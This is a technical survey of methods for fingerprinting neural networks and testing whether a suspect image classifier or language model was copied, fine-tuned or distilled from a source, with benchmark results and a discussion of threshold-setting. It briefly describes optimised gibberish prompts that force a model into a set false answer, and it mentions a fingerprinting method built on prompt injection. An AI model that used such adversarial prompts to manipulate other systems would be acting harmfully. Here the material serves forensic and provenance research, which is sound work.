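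The owner computes v from the source's weights. To cover many parts of the boundary, the owner also sorts the training pictures into n clusters according to the source's last layer and takes one picture from each. The fingerprint of a model f is its list of outputs with and without the pattern:

[f(x₁), f(x₁ + v), …, f(xₙ), f(xₙ + v)]

If the suspect shares the source's weaknesses, adding v should sharply reduce its confidence in its original answers. A second neural network, trained on fingerprints from stolen and independent models, turns each fingerprint into a vector. The score is the cosine similarity between the suspect's vector and the source's.

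The method was meant for distilled models, which IPGuard had not tested. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, Peng and colleagues found that the universal perturbations of distilled models departed from the source's main directions about a third as far as those of independent models. They reported detecting stolen models with more than 99.99 per cent confidence from 20 fingerprints.

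Later papers mostly report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen stolen model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Xu and colleagues tested universal perturbations and found AUCs of 0.91 on CIFAR-10, 0.92 on CIFAR-100 and 0.85 on ImageNet, the best results of any earlier method they tried. They also point out that a copier who learns the pattern can subtract it from incoming pictures, since it is the same in all of them.

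An owner can also use natural mistakes, without altering the pictures. *Are You Stealing My Model?* (Guan, Liang and He, 2022) introduced sample correlation, or SAC. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the owner selects pictures on which two groups of reference models give inconsistent answers, and compares how the outputs for different pictures relate to each other.

For example, the source may give similar probabilities for misclassified pictures 1 and 2 (a correlation of 0.9), but not for 1 and 3 (0.1) or 2 and 3 (0.2). A copy with correlations of 0.85, 0.15 and 0.2 differs from the source by 0.03 on average, while an independent model with 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 differs by 0.4. If fine-tuning shifts all the outputs in a similar way, the relations between them may stay similar even where individual labels change. The table of correlations is also the same size however many labels a model has,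 so two models can be compared even if their labels differ.

A source model's natural mistakes seem to be a good starting point for test inputs. AKH, a 2025 method by Godinot and colleagues, also starts from pictures that the source misclassifies. In the experiments in *IrisFP*, AKH had a higher AUC than IPGuard for all 11 sources, even though preparing AKH's test inputs took 11 seconds or less for two of the three sources timed.

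### Comparing outputs, neurons and layers

DeepJudge combines several measurements because Chen and colleagues think no single fingerprint works against every way of altering a model. A small value on any of its six distances suggests copying.

| Level | Distance | What it measures | Access to the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Robustness distance | Difference between the models' accuracy on adversarial examples | Black-box, labels only |
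| Outputs | Jensen–Shannon distance | Difference between their output probabilities | Black-box with probabilities |
| Neurons | Neuron output distance | Average difference between a neuron's outputs in the two models | White-box |
| Neurons | Neuron activation distance | How often a neuron is active in only one of the models | White-box |
| Layers | Layer output distance | Average distance between the two output vectors of a layer | White-box |
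| Layers | Layer activation distance | Neuron activation distance, averaged over a layer | White-box |

The owner makes adversarial examples for the two black-box distances from pictures that the source classifies with high confidence. For the other distances, the owner makes one input per neuron by altering a picture until the neuron's response exceeds a limit based on its maximum over the training data. Networks with different histories should differ most in such extreme responses. The test concludes that a model was copied if most of the distances fall below their thresholds, which are computed from independent models.

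On CIFAR-10, the average robustness distance was at most 0.32 for each kind of fine-tuned or pruned copy and at least 0.92 for independent models. The average Jensen–Shannon distance was at most 0.23 for copies and at least 0.60 for independent models. The gaps were even wider for the white-box distances. For example, the neuron activation distance was at most 1.65 for copies and at least 10.9 for independent models. Every distance had an AUC of 1 on 54 models, 30 of them copies. Results were similar for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), ImageNet and spoken commands. All the independent models had the source's architecture, which makes this a fairly hard test. However, Chen and colleagues also used these models to set the thresholds, so the absence of false positives is weaker evidence than it would be on new models.

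With the robustness distance, an independent model could look like a copy just because it is inaccurate. The source gets nearly all of its own adversarial examples wrong, so the distance is roughly the suspect's accuracy on them. It doesn't measure whether the two models make the same mistakes. One group of poorly distilled CIFAR-10 models, with an accuracy of about 40 per cent, had a robustness distance of 0.50, well below the threshold of 0.82. Their low accuracy may explain this as much as their origin does.

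The white-box distances compare neurons position by position, so they require layers of the same shape. A copier could increase all four distances by reordering the hidden units, unless the examiner first undoes the reordering. Plain weight cosine has the same weakness.

### Chains of pictures

A single picture near the boundary is either on the right side of a suspect's boundary or on the wrong one, and gives no indication of how far the boundary has moved. Xu and colleagues' method, ADV-TRA, replaces it with a chain of pictures that crosses the boundary in small steps:

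xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − sᵢ × sign(gradient)

The gradient points away from the target label, so each step against the gradient brings the picture closer to that label. An optimisation procedure chooses the step sizes sᵢ so that they shrink towards the boundary and the chain crosses it after a fixed number of steps. The chain then continues on the other side with the same step sizes in reverse order. After that it moves towards a third label, then a fourth, and so on.

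Suppose a chain has eight pictures, and the source labels the first four "cat" and the last four "dog". If fine-tuning shifts the boundary by one picture, the copy disagrees with the source on one of the eight labels. An independent model may answer "cat" throughout and disagree on four. If the chain continues for eight more pictures, from "dog" to "ship", and the independent model still answers "cat", it disagrees on 12 of the 16. Each additional boundary the chain crosses gives the independent model more chances to disagree, while a copy that follows the source's boundaries disagrees on only a few labels near each one.

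Xu and colleagues call the share of changed labels the mutation rate. A chain matches if this rate is below one half, and the score is the share of 100 chains that match. On CIFAR-10, average scores ranged from 61 to 96 per cent across the kinds of copy and from 12 to 14 per cent across the kinds of independent model. Chains that crossed only one boundary sometimes did worse than universal perturbations, but results improved greatly as the number of labels on the route rose from two to six. Very long chains failed because some got stuck before reaching the boundary.

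With the settings for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, each chain has about 40 pictures, so 100 chains need about 4,000 queries, compared with 100 for IPGuard. A service may charge for these queries, and its operator may notice them.

### Calculating the distance

*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, from March 2026, returns to single pictures but tries to calculate how far past the boundary each should go. Its method, AnaFP, starts from a picture that the source classifies correctly by a wide margin. The margin is the logit of the right label minus the next largest logit. AnaFP finds the smallest alteration δ that changes the source's answer, and multiplies it by a stretch factor s. At s = 1 the picture is on the boundary, and a larger s takes it further past. The calculation gives a lower and an upper limit:

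1 + 2ε / (c|δ|) < s < m / (2L|δ|)

The lower limit protects against changes to the model. Past the boundary, the new label's lead in the source model grows at a rate c, so at stretch s it is about c(s − 1)|δ|. If the copier's changes move each logit by at most ε, they reduce this lead by at most 2ε. The new label keeps its lead if c(s − 1)|δ| exceeds 2ε, which gives the left-hand side.

The upper limit keeps the alteration too small to change an independent model's label. Suppose that in every independent model, the original label's logit exceeds every other logit by at least m, and each logit changes by at most L per unit of alteration. The full alteration has length s|δ|, so it can reduce this margin by at most 2Ls|δ|. If that is less than m, every independent model keeps the original label.

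With |δ| = 0.5, c = 4, ε = 0.3, m = 6 and L = 3, the limits on s are 1.3 and 2. Because ε depends on the position of the picture, AnaFP tries many values of s and picks the one with the most room on both sides. If ε were the same at every distance, it would choose 1.65, halfway between the limits. If no value works, AnaFP discards the picture.

The limits would be a guarantee if the owner knew ε, m and L for every possible model. AnaFP estimates them from six derived or distilled reference models and six independent ones. Values close to the worst case among these models left no usable pictures. Median values left 56 pictures and gave an AUC of 0.957 on CIFAR-10, so the limits hold for typical models but not all. Even looser values left 1,158 pictures but lowered the AUC to 0.896.

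The test used 120 stolen models, 20 of them distilled, and 120 independent ones. The AUC was only 0.756 on the distilled models, but averaged about 0.99 across the five kinds of derived model.

### Where many boundaries meet

*IrisFP*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, changes the location of the pictures as well as their distance from the boundary, placing them near the point where the regions of all the labels meet. With C labels, the source should give the target label a probability of 1/C + b and divide the rest equally among the others. For ten labels and b = 0.2, the target gets 0.30 and each other label about 0.08. The value of b should be large enough that small changes to the model don't alter the answer, but small enough that the picture isn't deep inside the target's region, where independent models would give the same answer.

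This argument is plausible but intuitive. A picture close to nine boundaries could also switch to any of nine labels. Most of the support for the design comes from experiments.

IrisFP then makes several slightly different versions of each picture, each with its own randomly chosen target label. The source might label five pictures that look almost the same as "dog", "ship", "frog", "cat" and "plane". An independent model tends to give similar pictures the same label, so it would match at most one of these labels.

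Finally, IrisFP keeps only the groups that best separate nine stolen reference models from nine independent ones. For each group it calculates Cohen's d, the difference between the two average matching rates divided by their typical spread:

d = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

If stolen models match on 80 per cent of a group's pictures with a standard deviation of 10 points, and independent models on 30 per cent with a standard deviation of 20, d is about 3.2. The 40 groups with the highest d form the fingerprint, and testing a model against it takes 200 queries. Each group has its own threshold, and the verdict depends on how many groups match.

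This selection has a large effect on the results. For a ResNet-18 source trained on CIFAR-100, the AUC was 0.916 with nine reference models of each kind. With one of each, it was 0.792, slightly below ADV-TRA's 0.806 in the same experiments. The reference models included fine-tuned, distilled and adversarially trained versions of the source, and the test used these three kinds of change plus three others. Owners who can't anticipate what a copier will do may therefore get less benefit.

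### What the newer methods gained

The table gives each method's AUC in its own paper, followed in brackets by the best AUC of any earlier method in the same test. The IrisFP figures are for ResNet-18 sources.

| Dataset | ADV-TRA | AnaFP | IrisFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 (0.91) | 0.957 (0.878) | 0.893 (0.799) |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00 (0.92) | 0.893 (0.850) | 0.916 (0.806) |
| ImageNet | 0.96 (0.85) | – | – |
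| Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet) | – | – | 0.874 (0.823) |
| MNIST | – | 0.963 (0.906) | 0.854 (0.820) |
| Fashion-MNIST | – | – | 0.940 (0.845) |
| PROTEINS (graphs of protein structure) | – | 0.926 (0.854) | – |

IrisFP also had the highest AUC for each of five source models with the smaller MobileNet-V2 architecture (0.876 to 0.963) and for a vision transformer trained on Tiny-ImageNet (0.887). Every method in the table beat its predecessors on every dataset it was tested on.

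The columns can't be compared, though. ADV-TRA scored 1.00 on CIFAR-10 in its own paper, 0.878 in the AnaFP paper and 0.799 in the IrisFP paper. Part of the drop may come from the query limit, because the IrisFP experiments allowed each method only 200 queries, enough for about five of ADV-TRA's 40-picture chains. The suspect models also differed, since the 2026 tests included distilled models, which Xu and colleagues tested separately.

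Even very similar experiments can give different results for the same method. The AnaFP and IrisFP papers, written by the same four researchers, both used a ResNet-18 source on CIFAR-10, six kinds of change, 120 stolen models and 120 independent ones. Yet universal perturbations had an AUC of 0.850 in one paper and 0.732 in the other. This difference is larger than the 0.064 gap between AnaFP and IrisFP on this dataset, and neither paper compares those two methods directly.

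Methods that compare labels also assume that the suspect has the same labels as the source. If someone retrains an animal classifier to recognise road signs, it can no longer give the recorded answers. *IrisFP* suggests using the labels the two models share, and predicts worse results as the overlap shrinks. DeepJudge can still compare the early layers if the examiner has white-box access. It identified copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier that Chen and colleagues had retrained to recognise house numbers. A language model has no short list of labels, so an examiner has to compare other features of its answers.

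## Testing a language model by its answers and activations

Even an exact copy of a language model may not give the same answer as the source. At each step the model assigns every token a probability, and most services draw the next token at random according to these probabilities. If one token has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, two identical copies produce the same one only 52 per cent of the time, and a long answer involves hundreds of such draws.

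The provider's settings affect the answers too. A system prompt, which is text that the provider places before the user's message, can make the same model answer as a medical assistant or a museum guide. Some services also add passages from a database to the input. The examiner usually sees neither the system prompt nor these passages.

Separately trained models can give similar answers because their developers use much of the same public text. *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints* (2025) found that models differ slightly in how often they use certain words and grammatical patterns, but that models in the same family are often alike in this respect. For example, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA writes much like the 65-billion-weight one. Writing style can therefore suggest which family a suspect model belongs to, but not whether it was derived from the source model or trained separately.

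### Two tasks with similar methods

In service identification, the examiner has a list of known models and wants to find out which one is answering behind a service. The service uses the weights of one of these models, under unknown settings. In lineage testing, the examiner wants to find out whether a suspect model with different weights descends from a particular source. A fingerprint that works well for one task may work badly for the other, because identification requires telling neighbouring versions of a model apart, while lineage testing requires disregarding such differences when they come from fine-tuning.

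Asking a service which model it runs doesn't reliably identify the model. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64 per cent of new conversations, and that a system prompt could make every model tested claim another model's name.

Identifying a service can sometimes also provide evidence about lineage. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies a service by sending it about a hundred queries, each with a one-token answer, and comparing how often each answer appears. Bruckner could not statistically distinguish the answers of one company's flagship service, sold under its own brand, from those of an openly released Qwen model. If the company had presented the service's model as independent work, this result would be a reason to investigate the model's lineage.

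### Prompts that draw a set answer

For lineage, the closest relative of the classifier tests is a prompt that makes the source give a particular wrong answer. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProFLingo*, create such prompts as follows:

1. Choose an easy question and a false answer, such as "Where does the sun rise?" and "The sun rises in the north."
2. Put 32 random tokens before the question, followed by the words "simply answer:".
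3. Use the source's gradients to find replacement tokens that should make the false answer more probable, try a sample of them, and keep those that work best.
4. Repeat this for 256 rounds and save the best prefix.

The search minimises

L = −Σₕ ln P(false answer | prompt in template h)

where a template is the standard text that a service wraps around the user's message. The owner doesn't know the suspect's template, so ProFLingo adds up the loss over two common ones.

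A prefix that repeated "the sun rises in the north" might mislead any model. ProFLingo therefore builds prefixes only from fragments of words and excludes the keyword of the false answer. The resulting prefixes look like gibberish, so a provider could filter them out.

Jin and colleagues made 50 prompts for each of two sources and tested eight fine-tuned and eight unrelated models per source. The table gives the matching rates.

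| Source | Fine-tuned models | Unrelated models | Another model from the same developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12–58% | 0–4% | Llama-2-13B: 10% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 14–32% | 0–2% | Mistral-7B v0.2: 70% |

Unrelated models almost never gave the false answers. But the fine-tuned model with the fewest matches, CodeLlama, gave them on only six prompts, and Llama-2-13B, which isn't derived from the 7B model, gave them on five. Jin and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10 per cent, which they acknowledge is arbitrary.

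The 70 per cent for Mistral-7B v0.2 is higher than the rate for any fine-tune of v0.1. Jin and colleagues treat v0.2 as separately trained and argue that only the owner could train such a similar model. But v0.2 may have started from v0.1's weights, in which case the test flagged it correctly. modelDNA can report ties between the weights of v0.1 and v0.3, which suggests that Mistral trained its later versions from earlier ones.

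Fine-tuning the source lowers the matching rate, quickly at first. In Jin and colleagues' own run, the rate dropped from 100 to 72 per cent after 40 training examples, then declined more slowly, with a low of 24 per cent over 240,000 examples. One distilled model, MiniMA-3B, also matched on 24 per cent. Preparing a prompt took about an hour and a half on one graphics card, or roughly three days for a set of 50. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, by Hu, Jiang and colleagues, describes a later method that instead exploits models' vulnerability to instructions hidden in a prompt.

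### Comparing how answers shift

An examiner can also use ordinary prompts, change them slightly and compare how the two models' answers change. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) introduced a method of this kind called ZeroPrint. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, developed the idea further. Their method needs only text from the two models, and no training:

1. Take four programming problems and cut each to its first 20 words.
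2. Make four altered versions of each problem by swapping neighbouring letters in five words.
3. Send all 20 prompts to both models ten times, which gives 200 answers per model.
4. Convert each answer into a vector with a standard text encoder, which places texts of similar meaning close together, and average the ten vectors for each prompt.
5. Subtract the average for the original problem from the average for each altered version, and scale the difference to length one.

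Each model now has K = 16 vectors that describe how its answers changed. Let sᵢ be the source's change and tᵢ the suspect's change for the same altered prompt, and let s̄ and t̄ be the two models' average changes. The score is

τ = (1/K) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)·(tᵢ − t̄)

which equals

τ = (1/K) Σ sᵢ·tᵢ − s̄·t̄

The first term of the second formula measures how well the changes agree. The subtraction removes agreement that comes from a general tendency. For example, typing errors might make most models' answers shorter, regardless of the problem or the model's origin.

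Suppose there are only four altered prompts and each vector has two numbers.

| Altered prompt | Source | Derived model | Product with source | Independent model | Product with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.96 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.28 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | 0.80 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
| 4 | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, −1) | 0.80 | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
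| Average | (0.7, 0) | (0.3, 0) | 0.88 | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.66 |

Most of the independent model's fairly high average product of 0.66 comes from the first number, which is positive in nearly every row. The product of the average changes is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.63, so the independent model's score is 0.66 − 0.63 = 0.03. The derived model's score is 0.88 − 0.21 = 0.67. The second number goes up and down with the prompt, and only the derived model's follows the source's.

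### Running the model and reading its activations

An examiner who has the suspect model's file can run the model and record its activations. Such methods are dynamic but require white-box access, because a service returns the final text and not the activations that produced it.

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) runs the same 200 statements through both models. The statements come from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer wrongly. The examiner records one layer's activations in a table for each model, with a row for each statement and a column for each neuron. The score is the centred kernel alignment (CKA) of the two tables, the measure that AWM uses for weights.

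CKA is suitable because it compares relations between inputs. Its numerator, ‖AᵀB‖², equals the sum of the products of matching entries in AAᵀ and BBᵀ. Each of these matrices records how similar a model's activations are for every pair of statements. Suppose the source's activations for three statements are (2, 0, 1), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 0). The dot product of the first two is 4, and the other pairs give 0. If a copier reorders the neurons, the activations might become (0, 1, 2), (0, 2, 1) and (3, 0, 0), but the dot products are still 4, 0 and 0. The two models can also have different numbers of neurons, so REEF works on pruned models whose weight matrices no longer have the same shape as the source's.

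For Llama-2-7B, the average similarity across layers was 0.96 for derived models and 0.24 for unrelated ones. Telling a parent from other models in the same family is harder. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested REEF on 22 suspects, with such models among the candidate parents. REEF ranked the right parent first for 15 suspects and among the top three for 21.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AttnDiff*, a different team, record attention instead. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. For a prompt of N tokens, each head produces an N-by-N table of how strongly each token attends to itself and the tokens before it. AttnDiff examines how these tables change when one word reverses the meaning of a sentence:

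1. Write 60 pairs of prompts, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect".
2. Run both prompts of a pair through the model, and subtract one attention table from the other for every head.
3. Keep the three largest singular values of each difference. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads then has 3,072 numbers per pair.
4. Put the numbers for all 60 pairs into a table and compare it with the other model's table by CKA.

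Subtracting the attention tables makes derivatives much easier to distinguish from unrelated models. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared the ordinary tables, unrelated models had similarities of about 0.4, and two heavily fine-tuned derivatives scored only 0.51 and 0.29. When they compared the differences instead, the unrelated models scored below 0.23 and both derivatives scored 0.99. For a model with 7 billion weights, the 120 runs take about five minutes on one consumer graphics card.

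On a larger set of 36 Llama-2-7B derivatives and 33 unrelated models, AttnDiff had an AUC of 0.988 and REEF 0.987, a gap of about two of the 1,188 possible pairings of a derivative with an unrelated model. LLMmap, which compares the text of answers, reached 0.893, and ProFLingo 0.837. With a threshold of 0.25, AttnDiff caught every derivative, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged eight of the 33 unrelated models. With a threshold of 0.90, it flagged no unrelated models but missed eight derivatives.

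### LeaFBench

Results from different papers are hard to compare, so Shao and colleagues built a shared benchmark, LeaFBench. It contains 149 model instances built from seven base models: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion weights, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and TinyLlama-1.1B. Sixty-five instances have their own weights and include instruction-tuned, fine-tuned, quantised, merged and distilled models. The other 84 are the instruction-tuned models with various system prompts, sampling settings, passages retrieved from a database, or simple disguises, such as a small model that rewords each incoming prompt. Pairing every instance with each of 13 possible sources gives 1,937 tests.

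The next table combines Shao and colleagues' results with newer ones from Han and colleagues. Like ProFLingo, TRAP optimises prompts to make a model give a predetermined answer. Model Equality Testing checks whether two sets of answers could come from the same distribution. LLMmap and LLM DNA use trained components to compare answers.

| Method | Evidence | AUC | Derived models detected at 1% false positives |
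|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-deviation curves | Weights | 0.995 | 99% |
| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94% |
| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 63% |
| LLM DNA | Text | 0.806 | 29% |
| Gradient statistics | Gradients | 0.798 | 37% |
| SetPrint | Text | 0.776 | 40% |
| ZeroPrint | Text | 0.720 | 37% |
| TRAP | Text | 0.712 | 23% |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.654 | 36% |
| LLMmap | Text | 0.632 | 25% |
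| Average text embedding | Text | 0.581 | 28% |

Comparing weights gives by far the best results. Shao and colleagues suggest that activations are less distinctive because both models process the same inputs, which makes even unrelated models behave somewhat alike. Among the text methods, LLM DNA has the highest AUC, but SetPrint detects more derived models at the low false positive rate that an accusation would require, though it still misses three in five of them.

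The make-up of the benchmark affects these figures. The 84 instances that differ only in their settings are easy for a static method, since their weights are the same as those of seven other instances. They are also easier for the text methods than models with changed weights. On fine-tuned models alone, the four text methods that Shao and colleagues tested had AUCs between 0.505 and 0.619, not much better than guessing. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because only about one pair in seven is related. A method that always answered "independent" would be right about 86 per cent of the time, while LLMmap's accuracy was 84 per cent.

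LeaFBench's distilled models also don't test whether an examiner can trace a model trained only on the source's answers. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, is Qwen2.5-14B trained further on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The benchmark counts Qwen as the source, so the distilled model starts from its source's weights, which helps explain why static methods do so well in this category.

Han and colleagues also used LeaFBench to test where SetPrint's signal comes from. When they shuffled all 16 of a suspect's changes, so that each was compared with the wrong one, the AUC fell from 0.776 to 0.494. When they shuffled only among the four altered versions of the same problem, it fell only to 0.746. The signal therefore depends mostly on the problem rather than on the particular typing errors. One reason may be that all four changes for a problem start from the same average answer, so SetPrint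 still partly compares those original answers.

### Finding the model behind a service

For service identification, the hidden system prompt is often a bigger obstacle than changed weights. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, deal with it by using the service's own answers as test inputs. An auxiliary model first writes a question that suits the service, such as a question about containers for a programming assistant. The examiner then makes three comparisons between the service and each candidate model:

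- Both answer the same question.
- The candidate receives the first part of the service's answer and continues it, and the examiner compares the continuation with the rest of the original.
- Both receive the question, the service's answer and a follow-up question.

The service's answer already reflects its system prompt, so a candidate model given that answer gets some of the same context. In a preliminary test with four models, each generally assigned a higher probability to its own earlier answers than the other three did.

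The score for each comparison is the average of similarity in meaning and overlap in wording. The overlap is the number of short word sequences that two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. The method selects the candidate with the highest total score.

Li and colleagues tested 12 target models, each with 18 system prompts, against 27 candidates. With three initial questions, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first in 80.6 per cent of cases, compared with 48.1 per cent for ZeroPrint and 36.6 per cent for LLMmap. With one question, AdaptPrint did so in 56 to 66 per cent. Much of its advantage disappeared when the earlier methods could use reference answers collected under the other system prompts. With 12 candidates, ZeroPrint then reached 78.2 per cent and AdaptPrint 87.0, but an examiner rarely has such references for a real service. A specialised service may also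 refuse fixed questions. A filter for off-topic messages rejected 112 of 180 ZeroPrint queries and 3 of 54 from AdaptPrint.

The service may be running a model that isn't on the list. AdaptPrint can return "none of these" if the best candidate's lead over the second is too small. Requiring a larger lead rejects more unknown models but also more correct identifications.

Li and colleagues also tested whether AdaptPrint could identify a model's parent, using two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under six sampling settings each. It ranked the right parent first in 8 of the 12 cases. The result is encouraging, but two models with the same parent are too few to establish how well the method works for this task.

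Observing an agent for longer can make up for a weak signal. White and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, recognise chat agents from ordinary conversation, including agents whose system prompts were absent from training. Combining 50 conversations per agent raised their AUC from 0.768 to 0.943.

### When another model began the conversation

All these methods assume that the same model writes every reply. Tian studied a reseller that passes the first four turns of a conversation to the expensive model the customer pays for, then silently switches to a cheaper one. Later turns cost the most because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with each message, so switching after turn four saved 52 to 61 per cent of the bill.

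The substitute was hard to notice because it imitates the style of the turns it is given. Tian trained a classifier to recognise models by their writing and set it to flag about 5 per cent of genuine replies. The table shows the share of substitutes' replies it flagged.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Substitute's own conversation | After taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.97 | 0.72 |
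| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The size of the effect depends on the claimed model, and it was small for GPT-6.1 Sol. Training the classifier on conversations that one model had started and another had continued raised detection of DeepSeek presented as Sonnet to 0.83, but it did not improve detection of MiniMax, which was not in the training data.

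To find the cause, Tian had a third model restate the earlier turns in its own style while keeping their content. The substitute's later replies then became more like the third model's. Phrase copying explains little of this, since only 1.3 per cent of DeepSeek's sequences of eight words or tokens also appeared in the conversation history.

Asking for random choices, such as a coin flip or a digit, avoids the imitation but leads to the opposite error, a false accusation, because a long conversation also changes a model's random choices. When asked for a random digit, Gemma-3-27B answered 3 in 94 per cent of new conversations but 7 in 77 per cent of trials after a long one. In long sessions, an examiner with reference answers only from new conversations would have accused an honest provider serving Gemma every time, and one serving Sonnet 28 per cent of the time.

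Tian's remedy, Lineup, compares replies to the same history. At each turn under test, the examiner sends the full conversation to the official version of the claimed model m times. A scoring function, such as the classifier above, rates how much each reference reply and the provider's reply resemble the claimed model's writing. If b references score lower than the provider's reply and there are no ties, the turn's value is

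u = (b + V) / (m + 1)

where V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the provider is honest, its reply is just one more draw from the same model under the same conditions, so every rank is equally likely and u is uniform between 0 and 1. This holds for any scoring function, which is why Lineup needs no threshold fitted to reference models.

One turn gives little evidence. With four references, even a substitute that always ranks last gets a u below 0.05 only a quarter of the time. Lineup therefore combines k turns with Fisher's statistic:

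F = −2 (ln u₁ + ln u₂ + … + ln uₖ)

Suppose the provider's reply ranks last in three of four turns and second to last in the other, with values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Then F is 16.2. For an honest provider, F would exceed 15.5 only 5 per cent of the time, so the examiner rejects the claim that the advertised model generated these replies.

With four turns and four references per turn, Lineup detected 81 per cent of substitutions across six pairs of commercial models and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of honest sessions. The 16 extra calls cost about 45 cents for Sonnet. A fixed threshold on the classifier's scores detected 77 per cent, but only when Tian had set it on recent honest conversations with the same settings. An examiner seldom has such conversations. Lineup's references must also be recent. When Tian collected them two to four days late, Lineup rejected 3 of 24 honest sessions.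 A provider that knows the scoring function can also lower the detection rate by choosing replies that imitate the claimed model.

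## Deciding whether a match could be coincidence

An examiner can't interpret a similarity score without knowing how independent models score. A matching rate of 60 per cent is strong evidence of derivation if independent models match on 5 per cent of the inputs, but no evidence if they also match on 60 per cent. Examiners usually find this baseline by measuring reference models, whose origin they already know. Training such models is expensive, especially for language models, so it matters how many a method requires and what it uses them for.

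### Two uses of reference models

Some methods, such as conferrable examples, need reference models to build the fingerprint. Most methods also need them later, to set the threshold.

In their survey, Jiang and colleagues mark which methods need reference models, but they don't separate these two uses. The table does.

| Method | Kind | Needed to build the fingerprint | Needed to set the threshold | Marked in the survey as needing reference models |
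|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normality hash | Static | None | Independent models | Yes |
| Learned hash | Static | Derived and independent models | Independent models | Yes |
| Training record | Static | None | Repeated runs and separately trained models | No |
| HuRef, AWM | Static | None | Independent pairs | Not listed |
| Permutation test | Static | None | None | Not listed |
| IPGuard | Dynamic | None | Independent models | No |
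| Conferrable examples | Dynamic | Derived and independent models | Independent models | Yes |
| Sample correlation (SAC) | Dynamic | Two groups of models, to select misclassified pictures | Stolen and independent models, at least to choose the similarity measure | No |
| Universal perturbations | Dynamic | Five distilled and five independent models | Independent models | Yes |
| DeepJudge | Dynamic | None | Independent models | No |
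| ProFLingo | Dynamic | None | Independent models | Yes |
| REEF | Dynamic | None | Independent models | Not listed |
| Training-order test | Dynamic | None (one independent model helps) | None | Not listed |

The survey is inconsistent about which methods need reference models. It marks only IPGuard as needing none, though an owner can also build a normality hash or a set of ProFLingo prompts from the source model alone.

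The four methods in the table that the survey marks as needing no independent models all use them somewhere. The verifier of a training record sets the tolerance as a fraction of the distance between separately trained models. Cao and colleagues build IPGuard's fingerprint from the source model, but they have to test independent models to learn what matching rate those reach. *Are You Stealing My Model?* (2022) compares outputs by cosine similarity because this measure left the larger gap between stolen and unrelated models. DeepJudge's dependence is the most explicit, because it calculates its thresholds from independent models.

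### Setting the threshold

Chen and colleagues train 24 independent models for each dataset, half of them on the source's training data and half on different data. For each of DeepJudge's distances, they use a one-tailed t-test at the 99 per cent level to calculate a lower bound LB for independent models. The threshold is

τ = α × LB

where α is 0.9 for the black-box distances and 0.6 for the white-box ones. If LB is 0.90 for a black-box distance, the threshold is 0.81. Since most of the distances have to fall below their thresholds, a black-box test with only two distances requires both to do so. (Chen and colleagues write that a smaller α produces more false positives, but by their formula it lowers the threshold and so produces fewer.)

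The factor α provides a safety margin, which matters because a t-test can produce two quite different lower bounds, one for the average distance of all independent models and one for the distance of a single new model. A suspect is a single model, so the second bound is the relevant one. Suppose 12 independent models have an average distance of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The 99 per cent lower bound is 0.934 for the average and 0.893 for a single new model. An owner who used 0.934 as the threshold would wrongly flag about one independent model in five.

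A threshold that works in experiments may not work elsewhere. Cao and colleagues point out that the AUC is 1 whenever every copy scores higher than every independent model, even if the gap is tiny. They therefore propose a measure called ARUC, which is 1 only if every possible threshold separates the two groups. A wide gap leaves more room for error when models in practice differ from those in the experiment.

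*Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) gives an example of this problem. IPGuard, conferrable examples and a newer version of SAC all had an AUC of 1.00 on fine-tuned copies of a Tiny-ImageNet classifier, but their F1 scores were 0.83, 0.87 and 0.92. If the ranking was perfect, some threshold would have given an F1 of 1, so the errors probably came from the choice of threshold. A method would have an F1 of 0.83, for instance, if it caught all ten copies but also flagged four independent models.

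IPGuard's results on CIFAR-10 also show that a threshold that works in one experiment can fail badly in another. A threshold of 40 per cent would have produced no errors in Cao and colleagues' experiment. In the later experiment with ADV-TRA, independent models with the source's architecture and data matched on 63 per cent, so the same threshold would have wrongly classified most or all of them as derived from the source.

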